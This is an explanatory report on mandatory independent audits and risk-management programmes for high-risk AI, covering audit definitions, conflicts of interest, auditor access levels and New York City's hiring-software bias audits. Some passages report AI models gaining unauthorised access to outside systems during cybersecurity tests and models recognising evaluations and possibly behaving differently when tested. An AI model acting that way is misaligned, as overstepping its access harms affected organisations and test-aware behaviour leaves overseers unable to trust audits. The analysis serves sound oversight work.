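# Mandatory independent audits and risk-management programmes for high-risk AI systems

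## What audits and risk-management programmes are, and how they could prevent harm

Mandatory audits and risk-management programmes are legal duties that governments place on organisations whose AI systems could hurt people. An audit duty requires a company to have someone outside it check a system and report the result. A risk-management duty requires the company to keep looking for ways the system could do harm and to act on what it finds. New York City imposes an audit duty on employers that screen job applicants with software. The European Union's AI Act contains both duties. Similar duties applied to banks, chemical plants and food processors before they applied to AI.

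Laws usually place these duties only on high-risk AI systems, which are those a law treats more strictly because of the harm they could do. The definition varies between laws, so the European Union's differs from New York's. The duties also fall on different organisations. If a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently a doctor should see them, the software company is the developer, which EU law calls the provider. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the tool on people.

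### Audits and their neighbours

In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the result checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An auditor of the ranking tool needs a standard such as "the tool must not miss urgent cases among the old more than twice as often as among the young". Without one, the auditor can describe the tool but can't determine whether it passes.

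*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it. For example, counting how often the tool ranks a gravely ill patient too low is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit once somebody compares the count with a criterion and takes responsibility for the conclusion.

An impact assessment, which an organisation usually writes about itself, describes who a system might harm and what would reduce that harm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits by their outcome, requiring an effective external audit to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. Certification goes a step further, in that a certifying body declares that a product or organisation meets a standard, and customers rely on the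 certificate without reading the underlying audit.

In practice, people use the word "audit" more loosely than this. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that international standards reserve "audit" for processes and management systems and "evaluation" for products. Under those standards, the hospital's procedures would be audited but its software would be evaluated. Researchers apply "audit" to nearly anything. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses aerospace as its benchmark. Aerospace audits have external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where the faults arise. The paper reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Its search ended in November 2024, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's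 *Going pro* (2025) also found AI assurance work fragmented and largely ad hoc.

The terms for auditors are even less consistent. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" if the organisation does not, so regulators and journalists can count as third parties. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "third party" for ostensibly independent firms engaged to do the audit, and notes that journalism is not conventionally considered an audit. The same firm can therefore be "external" in one paper and "third party" in the other. It is safer to ask who employs, chooses and pays the auditor than to rely on these labels.

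An internal checker works for the audited organisation, as a hospital's own quality team does. Such a team knows the system and can improve it, but outsiders do not regard its findings as credible or independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). A contracted checker is an outsider hired by the company, and its job may have little to do with testing the company's claims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), an industry document, describes developers bringing in outside assessors for specialist knowledge or extra help during heavy testing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* counts work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. An independent checker has no stake in the result. This condition is hard to meet, and statutes often call auditors "independent"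 when the audited company chooses and pays them.

### The risk-management cycle

A risk-management programme is an ongoing process for identifying, estimating, reducing and monitoring a system's risks, with named people responsible for it. The following example, which uses invented figures, shows how the hospital's programme for its ranking tool might work.

The staff first identify ways the tool could hurt someone. A nurse points out that the tool relies heavily on temperature, but old people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often have no fever. Next, the staff estimate the size of the problem. They run the tool on last year's records, and it places 80 of the 400 sepsis patients over 65 (20 per cent) in the bottom half of the queue, compared with 48 of the 600 younger ones (8 per cent). To reduce the risk, the hospital has a nurse re-examine every patient over 65 within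 half an hour, whatever their ranking. In a trial, the nurses catch three-quarters of the misplaced cases, which would leave about 20 a year. The staff then monitor the risk by repeating the count every month, because the vendor will update the software, the laboratory will change its tests, and tired nurses will start to skip the re-examination. If a month's results are bad, the staff go through the whole process again.

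Two voluntary documents describe this cycle for AI, and legislators have borrowed from both. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released the first, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the hospital example, mapping is roughly the nurse's warning, measuring is the count, and managing is the re-examination and what follows it. Governing means deciding who is responsible for all of this. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter on the functions, describes their actions as neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. That flexibility suits a voluntary guide, but it gives auditors few criteria for passing or failing a company.

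Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is still the current text. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has also published a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

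The second document, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard from 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs the AI it provides or uses. Europe adopted the standard in 2026, and the edition from EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, is valid from 1 April. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), has no technical differences from the 2023 text. Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that organisations can be certified against. The certificate covers only the management system, so a hospital could hold one while its ranking tool kept ranking old people with sepsis wrongly.

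### What legislators hope to gain

Supporters of mandatory duties claim four benefits: the duties find faults, deter carelessness, inform the public and give regulators evidence.

Of the ways audits could prevent harm, finding faults has the most direct support. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested AI models before release and identified safety problems, which the developers then fixed. However, those developers had volunteered for the tests, and they may have been more willing to fix problems than companies forced to take part would be. Brundage and colleagues are more tentative about deterrence, suggesting that developers who expect outside review may invest in precautions earlier. They also argue that a credible audit would let buyers tell careful developers from careless ones, who can otherwise make the same claims at lower cost. Cen and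 Alur argue that regulators cannot enforce rules on AI without a systematic way to test for compliance.

One argument for making audits mandatory is that they are expensive. If only conscientious companies buy them, those companies bear a cost that their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to the firms that most need checking. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report, says the riskiest systems may need independent evaluation, which would draw on companies' own assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but most of the benefits they list are still predictions.

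### Four links between a duty and a repaired system

An audit requirement gets a harmful system repaired only if the law covers the system, someone finds the fault and reports it truthfully, and someone then corrects it.

The ranking tool could escape scrutiny at any of these points. A law might apply only to software that makes decisions alone, and the hospital can say that a nurse has the final word. If the law does cover the tool, the auditor might test its average accuracy without comparing results for old and young patients, or might lack access to the records needed for that comparison. Testing is difficult even for skilled auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An auditor who does find the gap might describe it as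 "within expected variation". And if the law requires only a report, even a frank one might lead to no action.

Some invented numbers show how the losses add up. Let the law cover 60 per cent of harmful systems. Let auditors find the fault in half of the covered ones, report 70 per cent of those faults truthfully, and let companies correct half of what the auditors report. Then the share of harmful systems that the duty repairs is

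0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105

or about one in ten. Of 1,000 harmful systems, the law covers 600, auditors find the fault in 300, truthful reports reach 210, and companies fix 105. None of the four figures is scandalous. An official looking at any one of them might call the programme a moderate success.

The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so money spent on the stronger factors is mostly wasted while one stays weak. Suppose auditors report only 10 per cent of the faults they find, with everything else unchanged. The duty then leads to the repair of 15 systems in 1,000. Doubling the auditors' skill, so that they find every fault in every covered system, would raise that to 30, and so would increasing truthful reporting to only 20 per cent. If truthful reporting stayed at 10 per cent, 900 of the 1,000 systems would go on doing harm even with perfect coverage, detection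 and correction.

The sum leaves out deterrence because it doesn't count companies that repair their systems before the auditor arrives. But deterrence depends on the same links. With the first set of numbers, a company that knows about a fault in a covered system faces a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance that a truthful report will expose it. With truthful reporting at 10 per cent, the chance falls to one in twenty, which will worry few companies. The sum also counts systems rather than injuries, so it would overstate the benefit of a duty that repaired 105 minor tools but missed the one used in every hospital in the country.

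Risk-management duties depend on the same four things happening, except that the company's own staff find and report the problems. Staff usually have far better access than any outsider, but their managers may not want to hear what they find.

### Evidence of compliance and evidence of less harm

Compliance evidence shows that companies did what the law required, such as filing the audit, writing the plan and appointing the responsible person, while outcome evidence shows that fewer people came to harm. For the hospital, a complete risk file is compliance evidence, and a fall in the number of sepsis patients left waiting is outcome evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies this distinction in a rubric that rates both the process an organisation followed and the quality of the results. Good compliance can accompany poor outcomes, and the reverse is also possible.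 A careful process can miss a fault that nobody imagined, and a hospital with very poor paperwork may still keep patients safe because its nurses are excellent.

Evidence of compliance is easy to collect because the law's own requirements produce the documents, so there is much more of it than evidence that harm was prevented. Compliance matters because a duty that companies ignore cannot fix anything, but evidence of it cannot show that the later steps needed to prevent harm took place.

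Simply comparing outcomes at firms before and after a law can misstate the law's effect. Suppose dangerous delays fell from 100 to 80 in the year after hospitals came under a new duty, while delays at similar hospitals outside the law fell from 100 to 82, perhaps because everyone bought a better blood test. The law's share of the drop is then about 2 delays, not 20. Legislators also tend to act after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever they do. The comparison can also understate a law's benefit, because people required to look for faults record more of them, so recorded harm can rise while real harm falls.

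Comparing firms covered by the law with similar firms outside it removes much of this problem, provided that outcomes in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Assigning the duty by lottery is better still, because the groups then differ only by chance, apart from the duty itself, but governments very rarely do this.

### When the client pays

Truthful reporting is the step most obviously under pressure, because in many audit regimes the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that gives a company a failing result may not be hired by that company again.

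When companies choose their own auditors, audits can become too lenient even if every auditor is honest. Suppose ten honest auditors differ only in how strictly they judge borderline results, and companies tend to hire the lenient ones. After a few years, the lenient auditors will have most of the clients and the strict ones will have moved to other work, without any auditor having changed a finding. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can decay into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and add that auditors' bias towards the client may be unconscious.

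Auditors, however, have a reputation to protect, because companies buy audits so that other people will believe them, and nobody believes an auditor known to pass everyone. This gives auditors a reason to be strict if the readers of audits can tell a strict auditor from a lax one and care about the difference. That incentive is weakest where the law requires the audit and the company only needs a document to file.

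Unpaid assessors can face as much pressure to please a developer as paid ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors of the most advanced AI models depend on developers for access to the next model, and may soften a finding to keep that access.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists four remedies: rules against selling other services to audit clients, legal liability for false assurance, standard criteria, and government selection of auditors. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors could be paid by insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk, from a pool administered by a regulator, or from an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any of these payment models over the others because so few people have tested them. The main exception they cite is an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

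## What an auditor can establish with different kinds of access

Even an auditor with no reason to please the client can report only on what the company lets them examine. By running the hospital's ranking tool, an auditor might find that it ranks patients without a fever too low. The vendor's emails might show that its engineers knew this a year ago. The auditor would need access to both the tool and the emails to establish how often the tool makes the mistake and who knew about it.

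### Published documents

With published documents alone, an auditor can check whether a company has disclosed what the law requires and whether its statements are consistent, but not whether they are true. AI developers often release a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. The card reported how often the model internally treated a situation as a test, but cheema found almost no estimate of how this changed its behaviour. An auditor can spot such a gap by reading the card, but needs access to the model or the company's data to fill it.

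Published code has similar limits. The social media platform X released the structure of its recommendation system without the trained parameters, which are the numbers a model learns from data. As Cen and Alur recount, outsiders learned that X took half of the posts it showed a user from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts. But they could not tell which posts a particular user would see, because two systems with the same structure can behave very differently after training.

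### Outputs only

Output-only access, also called black-box access, lets an auditor choose inputs, run the system and look at the results. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. An auditor could give the ranking tool two invented patients who differ only in temperature and see how far apart it ranks them.

Any failure an auditor finds through access to a system's outputs is evidence about the system itself, which is why Cen and Alur consider output access the minimum for a meaningful audit. The auditor can run the tests before anyone uses the system and reuse them after the developer changes its design. The company doesn't have to reveal its code.

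An auditor can prove that a system can fail by finding one failure, but tests without failures only limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

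This bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one a hundred times, and the system responded the same way to every rewording, the 3,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as 30. The bound would then be nearly 10 per cent. The calculation also doesn't cover people who want a harmful answer and keep trying until they get one.

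*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument partly on the fact that auditors can't test every input an AI system could receive. They have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Auditors who can see only a system's outputs also can't examine its parts separately. If a filter blocks a model's harmful answers, they see only the blocked result and can't tell how the model would behave without the filter.

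Asking the system to explain its decisions doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached those decisions. Output tests also give little guidance on how to fix a fault. A developer can train the model on the examples it got wrong, but Casper and colleagues warn that this may leave the underlying fault in place.

### Data on real decisions

Records of real decisions show what happened to people and how staff used the system's output. At the hospital, an auditor could compare each patient's ranking with the eventual diagnosis and see whether nurses corrected the tool's mistakes. Tests on invented patients can't provide this evidence because no nurse treated those patients.

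These records cover only situations that have already occurred, so an auditor can't use them to establish how the tool would perform in an epidemic or for kinds of patients the hospital has never treated. They may also leave out people's age, sex or race. Another company may hold the records. Auditors of hiring software in New York City, for example, have had trouble getting data from vendors.

The number of records limits what an auditor can conclude. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5 per cent risk of declaring a gap where none exists. The standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

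n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.842 to the 80 per cent chance. The middle term measures how much the selection rates would vary by luck alone.

Many employers don't have 385 male and 385 female applicants for the same kind of job. With 100 of each, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 30 per cent. Having many more men does little to make up for having few women, since the chance is still about 30 per cent with 1,000 men and 50 women. An audit of a small employer that reports "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the auditor had too little data. To detect a smaller gap, such as one between rates of 50 and 45 per cent, the auditor would need about 1,560 people in each group.

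A large sample of a hiring tool's results can establish that a gap exists between men and women, but not why. The women might have applied for more competitive jobs, or the tool might penalise career breaks. To separate these explanations, the auditor could compare men and women who applied for the same job, or run the tool on invented applications that differ only in the career break.

### Model internals

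Access to a model's internals, or white-box access, lets an auditor read its trained parameters, watch the intermediate calculations it performs on each input, and train it further. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes the search for failures much more efficient. The auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, rather than guess which inputs might cause one.

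An auditor who can train a model further can also test whether its developer has removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to display it. Several studies cited by Casper and colleagues found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. An auditor who saw only outputs would record the same refusal whether the ability had been removed or only hidden. If it was only hidden, customers allowed to retrain the model, or someone who stole it, could restore it.

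Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent, which output tests do poorly. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. With internals, the auditor can train a second program to predict from the chatbot's intermediate calculations whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program can't, the chatbot probably isn't using that information. This isn't proof, because the program may have been too weak to find it.

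Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that researchers had thoroughly explained only how models perform simple tasks. An auditor also can't learn from a model's internals why the developer made its choices or what happened to the people affected.

### Internal records and staff

Internal records include training data, code, incident logs and the developer's own test results. An auditor can use them to support claims about what a company knew and what it did about it. These claims often matter in court because, as Cen and Alur note, intent is a factor in assigning blame under much of US law.

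Records can also reveal the cause of a problem. Around 2017, Facebook's software for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes". According to Cen and Alur, this spread emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the ranking formula could have questioned the weighting much earlier.

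Having to prepare records for an outsider can uncover problems that a company missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar or worse severity. METR had not yet examined anything when staff found the fourth incident, so this is a small piece of evidence that outside review makes companies check more carefully.

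Records are a poor guide to how a finished model behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developer's other choices. An auditor can also receive too many records to use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Staff can explain which documents matter and what nobody wrote down, although they may have reasons to protect themselves or their employer.

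### Security and trade secrets

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals and to company records for rigorous work, and that every audit should disclose what access the auditor had. An auditor with full access to a model can also run every test that uses only the model's outputs, so deeper access can only add to what the auditor can find. The disagreement is over whether the additional findings justify the risk and expense of deeper access.

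Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur take the worry more seriously, because the more an auditor can see, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system. They consider the training procedure arguably a developer's most valuable intellectual property. Some laws protect such information. For example, under California's privacy law, the rules on risk assessments do not require a business to divulge trade secrets.

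Casper and colleagues reply that companies can give auditors deep access while keeping the model on their own servers. Auditors could develop tests on a mock version of the model for the company to run on the real one, or they could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and legal penalties already restrain financial auditors. The paper also suggests that employees may leak more know-how than auditors would, since AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers.

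Casper and colleagues acknowledge that making a remote connection both flexible and secure is still an open research problem, because some combinations of internal data would let an outsider reconstruct the model's parameters. They suggest a procedure for resolving developers' objections to auditors' requests.

Secrecy can also limit what auditors publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her objection is hard to answer while the company decides what counts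 as proprietary.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Cen and Alur agree that output-only access is sometimes insufficient, but they consider full access often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't tailor a separate procedure to every system. If a law asks only whether a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates, an auditor can check this from outputs and decision records. If a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, output tests alone are inadequate, because even millions of harmless answers could miss a rare failure or a dormant ability.

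### Why test conditions matter

A test shows how a system behaves under test conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the laboratory emissions tests required for US sale. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

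The researchers exposed the discrepancy without seeing the cars' software, but they could not determine its cause from their measurements. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before the company admitted, in September 2015, that its software fully ran the pollution controls only during tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency said about 482,000 cars in the country had the software and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

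Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that hiring managers can hide their preferences from an auditor, whereas the results of output tests on an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. This is reasonable for a simple scoring formula, which always gives the same result for the same input. But language models also respond to clues about who is asking and why, and a test can contain clues that real use does not.

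In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, measured one such effect in *user awareness in frontier models*. They gave two Claude models the same tasks while changing the supposed user's name, email address and background. They used 280 identities, divided equally between well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

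The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and the marks it gave to other answers were 0.11 lower out of 10. It refused borderline requests about as often for both groups. Shifts of this size would hardly affect an audit designed to detect a ten-point gap.

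Some individuals produced larger changes. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence about its own actions fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to do so for the linguist Emily Bender. When Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to her, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The user's identity or the possibility of a test appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of the reasoning traces from the newest GPT and Claude models, so an auditor who read the traces would rarely notice the effect.

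The researchers found nothing obviously harmful in these changes, but their results suggest that an audit using invented names and companies could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. The results also suggest that a well-known auditor might get different answers than an ordinary customer would.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let AISI monitor models were weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

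The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own automated audits came closer to showing this by examining the model's internals. They linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But, as cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Good results in such tests are therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use than they appear.

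Auditors can make their tests more realistic. AISI simulated a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in the standard version of the testing tool. But in other work by AISI, every model tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from data on real use when prompted to.

Chiodo favours sampling a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being checked, which is close to what the West Virginia researchers did with cars. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling real interactions doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems. Such sampling can reveal a fault that the tests missed, but only after people have started using the system.

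## New York City's annual bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city council passed the law in November 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it. The department finished its rules in April 2023, after two drafts and two delays.

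### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation about a candidate. It covers hiring and promotion for jobs at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to one. Screening at any stage counts, so a tool used only to choose who gets an interview can need an audit.

For the law to apply, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the law's scope depends largely on how that phrase is defined. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists three situations that qualify: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's rating 50 per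 cent each therefore needs no audit, but one that gives the software 51 per cent does.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers can use the same product and have different duties. Their duties depend on how each company describes its own hiring process, which applicants can't see.

The law exempts software used to search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). It also covers only tools in which a computer chooses at least some of the inputs and their weights. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a formula whose weights a manager sets by hand is exempt even if the manager intends to discriminate.

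Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, in the second half of 2023. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. They also counted 13 civil society organisations, but few unions, among those who sent the 46 comments in the last round. Some of the researchers had sent the department comments of their own, so they were not detached observers, but the exemptions they describe are plain from the text of the rules.

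### What employers must do

The law requires the employer or employment agency that uses the tool to have it audited. The vendor that built it has no duty under the law, mainly because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. A vendor may still arrange an audit, and its customers may rely on the results.

An auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Anyone else capable of impartial judgement qualifies. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and the company under audit can choose and pay its own, so auditors still have a conflict of interest.

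The employer must post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also disclose when it began using the tool and keep all this online until six months after it last uses the tool. It doesn't have to send the audit to the city, which keeps no public register.

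Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using such a tool, and state which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A standing notice on the company's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but under the department's rules employers need not provide one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They note that the law doesn't specify whether the daily fine applies to each tool, each applicant or each job posting.

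### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

What the auditor has to calculate is simple. If a tool accepts or rejects candidates, the selection rate is the share of a group that it moves forward. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 advance, their selection rate is 40 per cent. The auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

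If 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Auditors calculate this ratio for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. They don't have to examine age, disability or religion.

Many tools give candidates a score, and the employer decides how high a score is good enough. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. In one of the department's examples, a tool rates 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". Of the men, 54.3 per cent score above the median, compared with 44.7 per cent of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

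Comparing the rates at which men and women score above the median can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. Employers commonly set their own cut-offs, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), and an audit of scoring rates doesn't capture the effects of those cut-offs.

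Equal selection rates can also mislead. A tool that chose men for their skill and women at random could have an impact ratio of 1.0. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell software for complying with the law, warn in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the ratio can't establish whether a tool judges qualifications accurately. The ratio also doesn't measure what happens later, when managers interview the people the tool has passed.

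The usual benchmark for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under those guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and employers can still be sued if their ratio is higher.

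Local Law 144 uses the four-fifths rule's calculation but not its threshold. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. An employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 if the audit is recent and the summary is online, but failing to post the summary breaks the law even if the ratio is 1.0. Local Law 144 preserves applicants' right to sue under other anti-discrimination laws, so a published ratio could be used as evidence in court.

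### How pooled data can hide a gap

An auditor may combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. This can hide discrimination, as the following invented figures show.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Employer 2 | 100 of 400 (25%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.83 |
| Pooled | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 1.0 |

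At employer 1, women do much worse than men, and the ratio is far below four-fifths. At employer 2, men do somewhat worse than women. Employer 1 selects 20 more men than women and employer 2 does the reverse, so the gaps cancel in the pooled data. A woman applying to employer 1 would read that the tool treats men and women the same.

The city's rules allow employer 1 to post this result. An employer may rely on pooled data if it has never used the tool before or if it has given the auditor the records of its own use, so employer 1 only has to hand over its 200 records. In one of the department's examples, an employer may use a pooled audit even though it has three years of data, enough for an audit of its own. The companies in the pool need not have been hiring for the same type of job. The summary must identify the source of the data but need not give separate results for each employer.

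Pooling data from several employers can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply to one employer, which selects half of each group. Another employer has 100 male and 400 female applicants and selects a tenth of each group. Together they select 210 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, for an impact ratio of 0.43, because more women applied to the more selective employer.

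There is good reason to let some employers pool data, since small employers have too few applicants for a meaningful test and employers new to a tool have none. But the department could have limited pooling to these employers, just as it allows test data (data that don't come from real use of the tool) only when there is too little real data.

Gerchick and colleagues found that audit reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to repeat results from the same analyses. They couldn't establish why, although pooling data from several employers would be a lawful explanation. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that had posted it.

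### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In all, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

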